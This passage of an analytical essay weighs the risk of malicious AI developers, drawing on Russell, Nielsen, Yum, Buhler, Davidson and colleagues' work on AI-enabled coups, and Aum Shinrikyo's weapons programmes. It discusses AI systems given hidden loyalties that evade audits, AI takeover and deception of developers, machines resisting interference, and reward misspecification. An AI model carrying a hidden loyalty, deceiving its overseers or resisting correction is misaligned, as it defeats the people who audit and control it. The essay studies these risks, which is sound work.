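Russell's principles refer to human preferences in general, so a machine built as he intends would also take account of the villagers. In his essay he leaves open what to do about the preferences of evil individuals. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), he suggests giving zero weight to sadism, pride and envy, so that a sadist's pleasure would not count as a benefit. That would help against a malicious user, but a malicious developer can leave the rule out or build a machine that serves only one person's preferences.

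A villain may not want to build the safe kind of machine. Russell has called this the "Dr. Evil" problem, a name that also appears in the Psychology of Technology Institute's *Interview with Stuart Russell*. He doesn't claim to have solved it, and the closing slide of his lecture *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence* describes misuse and overuse as "completely unsolved" problems. CNN (2023) observed that his redesign would not stop AI from falling into the hands of malign forces.

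In his essay, Russell calls enforcement "more problematic" because nobody has managed to contain malware. He mentions the novels *Erewhon* and *Dune*, in which societies ban intelligent machines, and hopes for something less drastic. By 2025 he thought the most promising approach was computer chips that check whether software is safe before running it, according to *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025). Unlike his other safeguards, this one wouldn't depend on the developer's goodwill. It would still depend on chip-makers being willing to include the check, and a state that makes its own chips could leave it out.

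#### Does alignment research make things worse?

Russell regards malicious developers as a problem that his work leaves unsolved. Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, makes the stronger claim that much alignment research increases the danger. Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, starts from Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, there may be some technology, cheap and easy to make and use, that could end humanity or kill most of it. Nielsen calls such a technology a "recipe for ruin" and acknowledges that nobody yet knows of one. His argument then goes as follows:

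1. If such recipes exist, superintelligent systems could find them much sooner, and people with little money or expertise could then use them.
2. A well-behaved system may refuse to help, but other people will build or retrain systems that don't refuse.
3. Alignment makes AI systems more attractive products, which brings in money to build more capable ones.
4. Alignment research therefore brings dangerous capabilities closer without making the world better able to withstand them.

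Nielsen's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Paul Christiano, a researcher concerned about AI safety, began developing the technique in the mid-2010s. It later made ChatGPT polite enough for the mass market, and ChatGPT's success helped to start the race towards superintelligence. Nielsen compares alignment to arm strength for an Olympic swimmer, which helps up to a point, though a swimmer who trains only their arms will become a weightlifter instead.

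The example shows that safety research can speed up the industry, but not by how much. Companies had commercial reasons to make chatbots polite, and might soon have found another way to do so. Nielsen's fourth step also leaves out the possibility that well-aligned systems would help people build defences.

He calls this reply the best one that sceptics have. Governments and companies have usually dealt with a new technology's problems as they arose, and he expects this to keep working for a while, but he doubts it will once AI advances faster than institutions can adapt. He also points out that a simple attack can be very hard to defend against, which answers LeCun's argument about good AI better than the comparison with police does. But the size of the danger depends on whether a recipe for ruin exists and how hard it would be to block, and nobody knows either.

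Nielsen thinks the danger comes from the power that superintelligence confers, whoever or whatever wields it. His argument therefore covers more than misuse by a malicious developer, and it also explains why one good developer isn't enough. Unless a single organisation gains total dominance, he argues, others will build superintelligence too, and some of them will have incompatible goals.

#### Can you aim what you cannot align?

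Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a developer who can't align a superintelligence can't direct it toward malicious goals either. This implies that a developer's malice hardly matters until alignment succeeds.

The reply applies well to self-serving developers, because somebody who wants to rule the world needs a machine that takes orders. It applies much less well to omnicidal developers, who might be satisfied with a superintelligence that nobody can control. It also has little bearing on weaker systems, which companies already control well enough to sell.

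If the reply is correct and poor alignment protects us from malicious developers, then every improvement in alignment reduces that protection while also reducing the risk of accidents.

### Are bad goals easier to instil than good ones?

Yum, a philosopher at Ohio State University, developed this trade-off in reply to a 2023 argument by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini that language agents could make alignment much easier. A language agent combines a large language model with text files that record its goals, beliefs, plans and observations in ordinary sentences. The agent relies on the model for most of its reasoning, and the surrounding program uses the files to select the agent's actions.

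Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought that this design would help with three difficulties:

- **Badly specified rewards.** Researchers wanted an artificial agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for raising the bottom of the red brick. It flipped the brick over. A language agent can take the goal in plain words instead.
- **Goals that generalise badly.** An AI learned to open chests in a setting with many chests and few keys. When the researchers gave it many keys and few chests, it went on hoarding keys. A language agent could use common sense to work out that keys are useful only for opening chests.
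- **Reasoning that people can't inspect.** Most neural networks give no readable account of why they act. A language agent's goals and plans are there in its files for anyone to read.

Yum accepts all this for the sake of argument, but reasons that if language agents make it easier to align AI with human intentions, they also make it easier to align AI with harmful ones. He argues that more people will then build harmful systems, and that the harm will probably outweigh the benefits.

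The first inference is hard to dispute, because a method that takes goals in plain English works for any goal that can be stated in English. Yum also has good reasons to expect more harmful systems. Armies, governments and criminals all have incentives to build them, and fear of a rival can be reason enough, even without malice. Plain language also makes the method usable by people who can't program. He adds that merely believing alignment has become easy could encourage malicious people to try.

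Yum's claim that the harm will outweigh the benefits is weaker, and he calls his support for it speculative. He argues that some harms, such as extinction, are irreversible, while no benefit would secure humanity for ever. He adds that useful systems have to wait for regulators and public trust, which criminals ignore, and that causing harm is generally easier than sustaining a benefit. These are reasonable points, but his sample of good outcomes, which includes better cancer diagnosis and more productive workers, omits the benefit Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini sought, a lower chance of losing control of AI. Loss of control could also be irreversible, so the comparison should count preventing it as a benefit.

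Yum answers four objections:

| Objection | Yum's answer | How well it works for a malicious developer |
|---|---|---|
| Give only responsible people access | Algorithms leak, and trusted people can deceive, err or change | Well, if the developer needs somebody else's method |
| Build in refusals | Hackers and clever prompts get round them | The answer is hardly needed, since the developer can leave refusals out |
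| Misaligned AI is already dangerous enough | Misaligned systems often fail harmlessly, but an obedient one with a bad master reliably tries to do harm | Well for today's systems, less clearly for superintelligence |
| Malicious people can already do their worst | Unskilled people would gain most, and even powerful organisations struggle to make AI do what they want | Well, since training problems affect everybody |

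Yum also argues that an organisation that wants a terrible weapon may hold back for fear that its AI will make a mistake. If it could read the AI's plans, it might feel safe enough to go ahead. Its confidence could be misplaced, because the language model that interprets the files is itself a neural network whose workings people can't easily read. Yum notes that false confidence would be dangerous too.

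#### Truth and guardrails

Yum's main argument applies equally to good and bad goals, since language agents make both easier to instil. Nielsen thinks the two differ in difficulty. He argues that "understand reality as deeply as possible" is a simple goal, and that progress towards it can be checked against the world. An aligned system also needs guardrails, and people have to agree on which truths are too dangerous to reveal, even though their views differ and change over time. He concludes that unrestricted systems are intrinsically far easier to build than aligned ones.

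Nielsen expects many people who aren't malicious to want unrestricted systems. Armies won't want a system that withholds useful facts, and some open-source developers and idealists object to any limit on inquiry. Elon Musk has said that we need a "TruthGPT" that tries to understand the universe. Guardrails can also be cheap to remove. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that retraining an open-weight model to help with dangerous biology cost a few hundred dollars.

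Truth is a less simple goal than Nielsen suggests. A system could spend for ever counting the leaves on every tree, so its developer still has to decide which truths are worth finding. More importantly, a lack of restrictions does not make a system malicious. An unrestricted system will explain a disease to a doctor as readily as to a murderer, and it may have no aim beyond answering. Nielsen's asymmetry shows that guardrails are easier to leave out than to agree on. That mostly helps indifferent developers, who get an unrestricted system by doing less work.

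A malicious developer has to give the system a harmful goal, and how hard that is depends on the goal. Killing everyone is a simple aim to state, but keeping one family in power for centuries is complicated, because the system has to recognise loyalty, handle quarrels between heirs, keep the economy going and protect the ruler without imprisoning them. A dictator who wants this faces much the same problem of specifying complicated wishes as a philanthropist does.

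#### When malice goes wrong

A developer who tries to instil a cruel goal in an AI system could get it slightly wrong and still cause a very cruel outcome, because a terrible future may need only one important thing to be badly wrong. The outcome might even be worse than the developer intended, if the system learns to punish people but not the limits the developer wanted. A good future probably needs many things at once, such as health, freedom, company and something worth doing. If it needs ten such things and a developer has a 90% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, the chance of getting all ten is 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 35%. A slightly mistaken attempt at kindness could therefore lose most of what its developer wanted.

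The numbers are only an illustration, and the argument is strongest for small errors, because a large error might leave the system with a goal that has nothing to do with people. Yum points out that AI failures are often harmless, as when a program meant to write Christmas carols produced nonsense, so some malicious attempts should fail harmlessly too. But his examples come from weak systems, and an error in a superintelligence could kill everyone, whatever its developer intended. The extra danger from a failed malicious attempt is that people might survive under a system whose goal is to hurt them.

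### Is malice worse than carelessness?

A careless developer could also destroy humanity, and careless people are surely more common than people who want mass harm. Knowing how a malicious goal could get into a powerful system helps in judging whether malice deserves separate attention. Jim Buhler's *Breakdowns of conditions for malevolence to cause an AGI-related long-term catastrophe* (2023), which accompanies a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out the possible routes to an artificial general intelligence (AGI) with such goals. He means goals that value punishment, conflict, destruction, death or harm for their own sake, so a machine that destroys the world to make paperclips doesn't qualify.

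Buhler imagines a leading laboratory, AliceLab, which starts with no bad intentions and is about to deploy the first AGI, called Alice. A malevolent rival, RedQueenLab, might be a serious organisation or "some malevolent nerd in their bedroom". His routes fall into three groups:

- **The rival builds its own AGI.** RedQueenLab may get there by its own efforts. It may also steal crucial information from AliceLab, buy it from a criminal who did, or find it after somebody has published it. Its system must then survive long enough to matter, without another AGI overpowering it at once.
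- **A malevolent person takes control of Alice.** This could be an important employee, a politician with power over the laboratory, or an outside attacker who permanently corrupts the system.
- **A milder ill will turns into something worse.** The person's wishes could not cause a long-term catastrophe by themselves, but the system ends up with goals that can.

Buhler gives several ways the last of these could happen. A system might act on what its developer would want after more thought, and a resentful person's idealised wishes might turn out to be monstrous. Training might go wrong in an odd way. Or someone might reverse a benevolent system's goal, so that it works against the welfare it was meant to promote. Buhler notes that this reversal would require the original goal to concern welfare and how much of it there is, which a goal concerned only with paperclips would not.

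He also suggests that almost the same routes could produce systems inclined toward conflict. Spite or an unwillingness to forgive could do great damage if several powerful systems had to bargain with each other, even if none of them planned to hurt humanity.

#### Lock-in of malicious values

The best reason to fear malice more than carelessness is that malicious developers may want their values to last forever. A generous developer would probably leave later generations free to correct mistakes, and a careless one has no particular reason to make a foolish goal permanent. A tyrant has every reason to make his goals permanent, but past rulers had to rely on successors to preserve their order. Akhenaten, for example, suppressed the worship of Egypt's other gods, and the Egyptians restored it after his death. An AGI that never dies and never changes its goals could prevent such a restoration.

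Some philosophers hope that humanity will go through a long reflection, a period of careful thought before it makes irreversible choices about its future. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* argues that this may not change fanatics or people who endorse their own malevolence on reflection, because both would deliberately resist correction. Fanatics often forbid doubt and regard those who disagree as evil, so they may see an invitation to reconsider as an attack.

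However, the argument overstates the importance of the developer's intentions. Russell expects a sufficiently capable machine with any fixed objective to defend itself against interference, because interference would stop it from achieving the objective. A careless developer could therefore cause lock-in without wanting it. Extinction is also permanent, but a malicious developer is more likely than a careless one to keep victims alive in permanent suffering instead.

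Even this difference is a matter of degree. A system might become spiteful by accident, because spite is sometimes an advantage in bargaining, and a failed attempt to build a benevolent system could also cause suffering. There are also practical reasons for doubt. Good security would stop many malicious people without anyone studying their motives, and publicity about what they could do might give some of them ideas.

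#### How much worse would it have to be?

If malicious developers are one fiftieth as likely as careless ones to cause a catastrophe, a malicious catastrophe must be 50 times worse to carry the same expected harm. For example, suppose the chances are 0.1% for malice and 5% for carelessness (both figures are invented). If a careless catastrophe does 100 units of harm, its expected harm is 5 units. A malicious one would have to do 5,000 units of harm to match that, because 0.1% of 5,000 is also 5.

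| How many times worse the malicious catastrophe is | Malice's share of the total expected cost |
|---|---|
| 1 (equally bad) | 2% |
| 10 | 17% |
| 50 | 50% |
| 500 | 91% |

If both catastrophes mean extinction, they are equally bad and malice accounts for only 2% of the expected loss. For malice to account for half, its outcome has to be far worse than extinction. The earlier calculation about racing scored a superintelligence under responsible control at 1, an uncontrolled one at 0, and one under a bad developer at *b*. On that scale, carelessness loses 1 point and malice loses 1 − *b*. Malice accounts for half if it loses 50 times as much as carelessness, which requires *b* to be −49. Someone who thinks the worst tyranny is as bad as a good future is good would set *b* at −1. Malice would then be twice as bad as carelessness and account for about 4% of the expected loss.

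People who care most about preventing extreme suffering may find −49 plausible. A permanent tyranny over enormous numbers of people or other minds could contain more suffering than anyone can picture, and some people give great suffering much more weight than great happiness. Anyone who expects even the good future to hold nearly as much misery as joy will think that extinction loses little, and a moderately cruel regime could then easily be 50 times worse.

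The best use of people's effort depends on how easily each risk can be reduced, as well as on its share of the expected harm. If a year's work could cut the chance of a malicious catastrophe by a tenth, but the chance of a careless one by only a hundredth, the malicious outcome would need to be just 5 times worse for work on either risk to do equal good. If the careless risk were easier to reduce, the malicious outcome would need to be more than 50 times worse.

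The two risks are also hard to separate. In several of Buhler's routes, the malicious person steals from AliceLab, infiltrates it or takes over its system, so poor security at AliceLab, a well-meaning laboratory, is part of the cause. Better security at AliceLab would reduce the danger from malice even if nobody identified the person it stopped.

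## Scenario analysis of AI developers who seize power

Security measures that can keep intruders out of an AI laboratory do much less to stop the person who runs it. That person may not want to destroy anything, since a developer who wants to rule a country needs its people working and its army obedient. Tom Davidson, who studies this danger at the research organisation Forethought, ranks it above terrorists' use of AI to make biological weapons. In episode 46 of the AI safety podcast *AXRP*, he says that few people want everyone dead, whereas very many want more power, and many of those will have a lot of control over AI anyway.

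### Why coups need so many people

In a military coup, soldiers overthrow the government. In an executive coup, a leader who already holds office removes all checks on his power, including the courts and the legislature, as happened in Venezuela. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Some needed very few soldiers. Sixty deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

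Ten soldiers can't hold a country unless thousands of others let them. Davidson takes his explanation of why they would from *Seizing Power*, a book by Naunihal Singh. Soldiers don't want to fight each other, so in a crisis most of them try to end up on the winning side. The plotters therefore have to convince everyone that everyone else has already accepted the coup. They capture the radio station and announce that the generals support them. Sometimes they call the commanders together and declare that all of them have agreed. If nobody objects, each commander takes the others' silence as consent.

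This is hard to do in an established democracy, where soldiers expect each other to defend the constitution. The plotters also need cooperation afterwards, because they need people to collect taxes and run power stations. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that faced so much discontent that it handed power back to a more democratic government.

AI workers could remove both obstacles. Robot soldiers that obey one person would not need persuading, and AI officials could keep the ministries open through a general strike. The new ruler could then replace even the allies who helped. Davidson told AXRP that it might be enough if 10% of a country's military AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. A rule that AI systems must stay out of politics, even if meant as a precaution, would help the plotter by keeping the other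 90% from intervening.

### What the AI would have to do

Davidson and colleagues assume AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, controlling military systems, planning strategy, running public administration, persuading people and breaking into computers. It would also control robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers. They wrote in April 2025 that such AI was far beyond existing systems, but that many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible within five or ten years.

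They also estimate how large an AI workforce one company could run. By 2030 the largest AI company might have enough chips for about 10²³ calculations a second. Estimates of the human brain's computing run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ calculations a second. If AI uses each calculation as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion AI workers around the clock. The range is wide because nobody knows how much the brain computes. Even the low estimate is enough for the argument, because a million expert workers who obey one person would be unprecedented.

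The quality of the work is less certain than the quantity. Davidson was surprised by how well AI did in studies of persuasion, but he expects skill at political strategy to come later than skill at coding or mathematics, where a computer can quickly check the answer. He doesn't think an executive coup requires a strategic genius, though. A president whose robot army obeys him personally would need little strategic advice.

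### Three risk factors

**Open loyalty to leaders.** A head of state could insist that military AI obey the commander-in-chief, and could claim a legal basis for it. Davidson believes that a robot army loyal only to the president would violate the intention of the US Constitution, but he isn't confident that its text forbids one. In one of the report's scenarios, engineers train military systems to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, and the systems obey some illegal orders. Somebody has to settle that question for the machines in advance, perhaps in a hurry because a war is coming, whereas human soldiers can leave it open until a crisis.

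An AI system with a hidden loyalty appears to serve its users and the law while working for somebody else's interests. Davidson and colleagues think the leaders of AI projects are most likely to want this, although a government official, an employee or a foreign spy might too. In 2025 they judged that it would be very hard to give a prominent system a hidden loyalty without anyone noticing, but they expected this to change as AI took over the work of building AI.

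**Exclusive access.** Davidson and colleagues expect fewer groups to have access to the best AI, which would make it harder for others to stop one of them from seizing power. The cost of developing a leading model was rising 2.5-fold a year, governments may merge projects for security, and a company whose AI does its research could leave the others behind. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the four months after AI research becomes fully automatic. Three years of progress is roughly the gap between GPT-2, which wrote rambling paragraphs, and ChatGPT.

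Access could also narrow inside a company. A company that has built a dangerous AI, such as one that can design weapons, has good reason to keep it from the public and from most of its own staff. Its chief executive may exempt himself from this restriction. Keeping the AI from terrorists would then also leave him as one of the few people who can use it.

Each factor makes the others worse. AI researchers who openly obey the chief executive could give later systems a hidden loyalty, and someone with exclusive access to the best AI advice would be better at getting loyal systems adopted.

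### Who might try

Davidson and colleagues name leaders of the top AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage such a coup. They don't say how many of these people would want to. In the most plausible cases, they write, someone starts by seeking a moderate amount of power and then seeks more. Another motive is fear of a catastrophe unless the right person takes charge. A developer who began with good aims could end up staging a coup in either way.

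A company head trying to seize power would already have the best AI, but would have to hide what the company was doing, and a test invented five years later might expose it. A head of state could openly demand loyal AI systems and claim the right to them. Davidson thinks a power grab by a head of state is most worrying in countries that are already autocratic, such as China and Russia, where the ruler holds much of the power.

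Amodei's essay of January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology*, discusses authoritarian governments and then calls AI companies like his own "the next tier of risk", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He points out that these companies control large data centres, train the leading models and know best how to use them, and that some could influence tens or hundreds of millions of users. Fortune (2026) reported that he told the investor Nikhil Kamath a month later that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in the industry, which he said had come about almost by accident.

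A warning about one's own industry deserves more trust than a warning about a rival. But Amodei's example in the passage Axios quotes is a company that brainwashes its customers through its products, which is quite different from using a robot army. The example supports the claim that AI companies hold dangerous power more than it supports any particular account of a coup.

### How the head of an AI company might do it

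Davidson and colleagues illustrate their argument with the fictional Nathan Reeves, who runs a US government AI project. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and eventually surrounds the White House with combat robots when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict. The table shows the same steps for the head of a private company.

| What happens | What could stop it |
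|---|---|
| The company's AI takes over AI research, and the company pulls far ahead | A rival keeps up |
| The head replaces human researchers with AI systems that obey only the head | Staff or the board refuse, or go to the press |
| The head has those systems give their successors a hidden loyalty | Auditors with equally capable AI find it |
| The successors help to design military systems, which inherit the loyalty | Military engineers spot it, or the inheritance fails |
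| The armed forces replace many soldiers with these systems | Commanders buy from several companies and keep enough human troops |
| In a political crisis, the head orders some systems to seize the government and others to stand aside | The remaining forces act together before the coup looks finished |
| AI workers replace people who strike or resign | Other countries intervene, or the AI systems stop obeying |

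The hardest step for a developer plotting to seize power is probably extending its AI's loyalty from the company's own systems to military ones. Davidson explained on AXRP that an automated army would use hundreds of AI systems to run hundreds of kinds of equipment, rather than one model in identical robots. The loyalty would have to survive design work by contractors who are already on guard against Chinese spies. Davidson thinks this might turn out to be impossible. If it is possible, he suggests letting one company's AI operate a robot while a competitor's AI can switch it off.

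Others can most easily stop the plot in the stages near the top of the table, while people still do the research. After that, the obstacles the plotter faces depend increasingly on the quality of the AI, which the plotter may be alone in having.

A company could seize power without the military. In another of the report's scenarios, a firm with a near monopoly on advanced AI earns trillions of dollars and builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders the factories to make an army of drones. Davidson and colleagues find this more plausible than a company secretly building an army from the start, because the factories have an innocent purpose until the last moment. The government would have plenty of warning that the company was getting too big, but competition lawsuits often take years.

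There is little historical precedent for judging either version. Davidson knows of no weapons manufacturer that used its own products to seize power. Such a manufacturer would have needed trained soldiers to operate its weapons, and the army had other suppliers. Both protections could disappear if weapons operate themselves and one company's AI designs them all. The nearest precedents are American companies in poor countries, such as the fruit company behind the phrase "banana republic", but they arranged for somebody else's army to carry out the takeover.

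### Coups and AI takeover compared

In an AI takeover, AI systems seize power for goals of their own. Researchers have studied this possibility for longer than they have studied AI developers seizing power, and much of the sequence is the same in both scenarios.

| | AI takeover | Coup by a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Where the goal comes from | Training produces it by accident | A person chooses it |
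| Who hides it | The system, by its own wits | The person, with help from other AI systems |
| How it reaches the army and government | People trust the system and install it | The same |
| How it gains control | It uses or disables military force | The same |
| Who rules afterwards | The system | The person, if the system really obeys |

When a developer uses AI to seize power, the AI serves the developer's goals rather than its own, and the developer ends up in control. The steps in between are almost the same as in a takeover by the AI itself, so an audit that looks for concealed aims, or a record of what a company's largest computers are doing, helps against both.

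Concealment is easier for an AI system with a human accomplice. A system deceiving its developer alone must work out which tests are coming, while a hidden loyalty could have a whole research effort helping to conceal it. Davidson therefore strongly expects hidden loyalties to become feasible before deception by a system acting alone. An executive coup may need no concealment.

On AXRP, Filan objected that a chief executive who creates a system with a hidden loyalty has proof that such systems can exist, and ought to wonder whether this one is secretly working for itself. Filan added that even a 5% chance of that might deter someone who already has a very comfortable life. Davidson replied that a company willing to release the system has already accepted that risk, and that adding a loyalty needn't increase it. He conceded that a plotter would want to spread the system through the army faster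 than an honest company would, and that anyone seriously worried about losing control would hesitate.

So Filan's objection gives some reassurance about cautious plotters but very little about reckless ones. A reckless plotter might carry out a successful coup and then lose control of the country to the AI. This is the case in which loss of control starts from a bad goal. People living through it might not know which kind of takeover it was. The forum post *New 80k problem profile* records the complaint that most takeovers would involve both humans and AI systems seeking power.

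This also limits how much failed alignment can protect us. If everybody knew that AI systems were disobedient, a sensible president wouldn't give them an army, but a president who wrongly believed they were obedient would go ahead, and the coup could still succeed for a time. What the president believes about the systems' obedience therefore matters more than whether they are obedient. Yum argued something similar when he warned about false confidence in language agents.

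### How likely is it?

The report calls the risk serious but gives no overall probability. On AXRP, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, a number he called "very made up". He gave about the same figure for AI takeover.

He considers several of the conditions likely, including that very few companies will develop superintelligence and that their heads will want somewhat more influence than they have. He cites Elon Musk's changes to the chatbot Grok as a small sign of that desire for influence. He is less sure that an executive would do something really egregious before anybody imposed checks, or that the plan would then work technically. He gives two such steps a 40% chance each, which yields 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, and treats the result as roughly 10%.

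While explaining this, he began to think the figure should be higher, because a company head and a president are separate routes to a coup and perhaps he should add their chances. If each route had a 16% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one coup would be 1 − 0.84², or about 29%. If each step had a 20% chance instead of 40%, a single route would have a 4% chance. He also set no date by which the coup would have to happen. The estimate is evidence that someone who has studied the subject takes it seriously, and it shows which two steps he is unsure about. It is too imprecise for any comparison with other risks that depends on whether the chance is 5% or 20%.

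### Would staff or rivals prevent it?

Filan remarked that if a company told its employees to keep quiet about a coup, the rest of the world would hear of it, and Davidson agreed. His report argues that the plotter can wait until AI has replaced the employees. That is convincing about the later steps, but the plot must first pass through a period when employees are still there to see their jobs, and their access to the best models, move to systems that answer to one person.

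Employees would find it hard to speak out because the company may not have broken any law yet. The change would look like ordinary cost-cutting and tighter security, and an engineer who went to the press could report only a suspicion. Davidson wants employees to decide beforehand what would make them speak out, and to insist on positive evidence that nobody could give an AI a hidden loyalty without their noticing. This seems right, since employees who wait for proof may lose their jobs before they can resign in protest.

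Rival companies are a stronger obstacle. If two of them train their systems separately, each one's AI can inspect the other's, and a hidden loyalty in one is no reason to expect the same loyalty in the other. This protection lasts only while the rivals stay close, and the evidence in Davidson and colleagues on whether they will is mixed. They predict fewer leading projects, but they also cite a database in which four groups trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020 and more than twenty did so afterwards. They also report that the computing needed to match a given level of performance falls threefold each year. Latecomers can therefore catch up with less computing, unless automated AI research lets the leader pull far ahead. Much of this scenario depends on the uncertain forecast that it will.

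Competition between companies is a weaker safeguard against a president seizing power than against an AI developer doing so. Only the state can install software on its robots, and several companies competing for government contracts may find it harder to refuse a president's demand than a single company would.

### Sudden seizure or slow concentration

Rose Hadshar, one of the report's three authors, has since written about a wider problem. *Extreme power concentration* starts with the present, in which the three richest men are together worth over a trillion dollars and almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. In a December 2025 interview with Qureshi for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Hadshar described a future in which American voters keep getting richer and elect whoever promises the nicest material benefits, while a few oligarchs decide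 foreign policy, investment and what everyone else gets to hear. According to Qureshi's summary, Hadshar thinks that growing inequality and a declining ability to understand the world could be just as dangerous as a deliberate grab for power.

The two accounts overlap, so this may not be a reason to worry less about coups. Davidson and colleagues mention a company that grows until it owns most of a country's resources, perhaps without breaking any law, though they leave that path out of their analysis. They also compare AI with oil. A government funded by oil revenue depends less on its citizens' taxes and tends to become less accountable to them, and the same might happen to a government funded by taxes from AI companies. Its citizens would then find a coup harder to resist.

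Slow concentration of power is harder to stop than a coup, because almost everything in the right-hand column of the coup table requires somebody to notice a wrong and object. A slow concentration may involve no plot, and the developers may be merely indifferent. But a successful coup may leave one person answerable to nobody, while a handful of oligarchs can still quarrel and restrain each other. That seems a good reason to keep studying coups even if slow concentration is more likely.

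### Could the warning make things worse?

Anyone who expects a rival to seize power has a new reason to race. The earlier calculation showed that racing looks better the worse the rival seems, so a rival who wants to be a dictator makes it look much better. A government might also respond to fears about companies by taking over all of their AI work, but this would create a single project with one person near the top, the arrangement that makes a coup easiest.

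Davidson and colleagues advise against a single national project unless other dangers make it necessary. Davidson thinks that a very carefully designed one could still be safer than the almost unconstrained companies of 2025, and that several regulated projects would be safer than either. They argue that even a president or a chief executive should want strong protections against everyone, themselves included, because nobody knows who will be in a position to seize control.

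That argument works well on people who are unsure of winning. A chief executive who is two years ahead and knows it has less reason to be persuaded, so the best time to make the argument is while the race is close. Davidson also advises against always talking about coups, because it sounds like an accusation. He prefers to ask for "system integrity", meaning that an AI system does what its makers claim and that nobody has tampered with it. A company can agree to prove this about its product without admitting that its chief executive might be the danger.

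## Historical evidence on people and groups that sought mass harm

Anyone who writes rules for AI developers has to judge how often people who want to cause mass harm also have the means to do it. Advanced AI is too new to have much of a record, so the nearest evidence comes from a doomsday cult, an anthrax attack that the FBI blamed on a government scientist, and twentieth-century dictators.

### Aum Shinrikyo

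The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) is the most detailed account of the cult's weapons and draws on interviews and correspondence with former leaders, some of them on death row. Philipp Bleek, a political scientist who worked on the early stages of the study, writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that nobody seems to have questioned the leaders in detail about their biological weapons before the study, because the Japanese authorities were more interested in the chemical weapons that had hurt people.

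Aum began peacefully in the mid-1980s as a Tokyo yoga studio. Its founder, a half-blind acupuncturist who later took the name Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalypse and at first taught that his followers could avert it. Later he taught that it was inevitable and only they would survive, and finally that they should hasten it by attacking people. The cult did not quite aim to kill everyone, since its members expected to survive.

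Its violence also escalated gradually. In late 1988 a follower drowned by accident during a ritual, and Asahara had the body burned to avoid attention. The dead man's best friend tried to leave the cult, and members killed him. Later in 1989 they killed a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son. Bleek argues that each crime made the next easier and tied the killers to the group, because they could no longer leave without fear of prosecution. Only about a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the attacks. Ordinary members staffed the weapons plants, probably often without knowing what the plants were for.

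Asahara seems to have turned from planning to survive the apocalypse to planning to start it after the 1990 parliamentary elections, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes. Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. The Mackenzie Institute reports another 35,000 in Russia and cites a Japanese police estimate that the cult had more than $1 billion in assets. A 1995 US congressional report lists the leaders' qualifications. Masami Tsuchiya, the chief scientist, had a master's degree in organic chemistry and reportedly joined because the cult had better research facilities than his university. The head of public relations had a master's degree in artificial intelligence and had been an engineer at Japan's space agency.

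### Why so much effort killed so few people

Some of Aum's projects were close to science fiction, and it pursued them less seriously than its work on germs and poisons. Members visited an archive in Serbia to read about earthquake machines, took an interest in space mirrors several miles wide, and bought land in Australia to look for uranium.

In 1990, members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo drove trucks past two US naval bases, Narita airport, the Japanese parliament and the Imperial Palace, spraying a liquid that they believed contained a deadly toxin. Nobody fell ill, and the police noticed nothing. One member had nearly drowned in a tank of the liquid and stayed healthy. In 1993 the cult tried anthrax, spraying it from the roof of one of its buildings in a residential neighbourhood. Neighbours complained about the smell, and the police took samples but did not test them until after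 the cult's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway. Bleek thinks the cult most likely never had a dangerous strain of either anthrax or the bacterium that makes the toxin, and that other obstacles would have stopped it even if it had.

The chemical programme did kill people. In 1994 the cult used sarin against three judges in Matsumoto who were hearing a case against it. According to Fox News, the judges survived, but the wind shifted and eight people died in a nearby apartment building. For the Tokyo attack, The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror* gives 13 deaths and more than 5,000 hospital admissions, while the Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo* gives 12 deaths and about 6,000 people who sought medical attention. Danzig and colleagues judge that the chemical programme was more capable than the Tokyo attack suggested, so the low number of deaths was partly luck.

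Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, explained the difference between the two programmes when he presented the study. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that he said a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". The head of Aum's biological work had studied veterinary medicine and virology and lacked that practical experience with bacteria. Training a leading AI system from scratch is probably more like the biology, since it takes a large team that has done it before. Fine-tuning an open-weight model is closer to following a recipe.

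Aum also managed its work badly. It took up projects on Asahara's whim and dropped them when they proved difficult. It was also afraid of the police, and didn't order germs from legitimate collections because it feared that somebody could trace the order. In autumn 1990 police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, without knowing that the cult was building weapons plants on the land. The cult took the arrests to mean that a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, which set the programme back.

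A malicious AI developer would have less to fear from such accidents. It could buy chips, hire engineers and train large models openly, because honest companies do the same. Investigators who visited its laboratory would need to know what it was training a model to do, and they could not learn that by looking at the computers.

Asahara concluded from his failures that American warnings about biological terrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. Danzig compared the danger to Russian roulette, in which one group after another pulls the trigger on an empty chamber until one finds a loaded chamber. Aum's history supports this comparison in one respect, because the group kept trying after each failure and eventually found a weapon that worked.

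### An insider with the right skills

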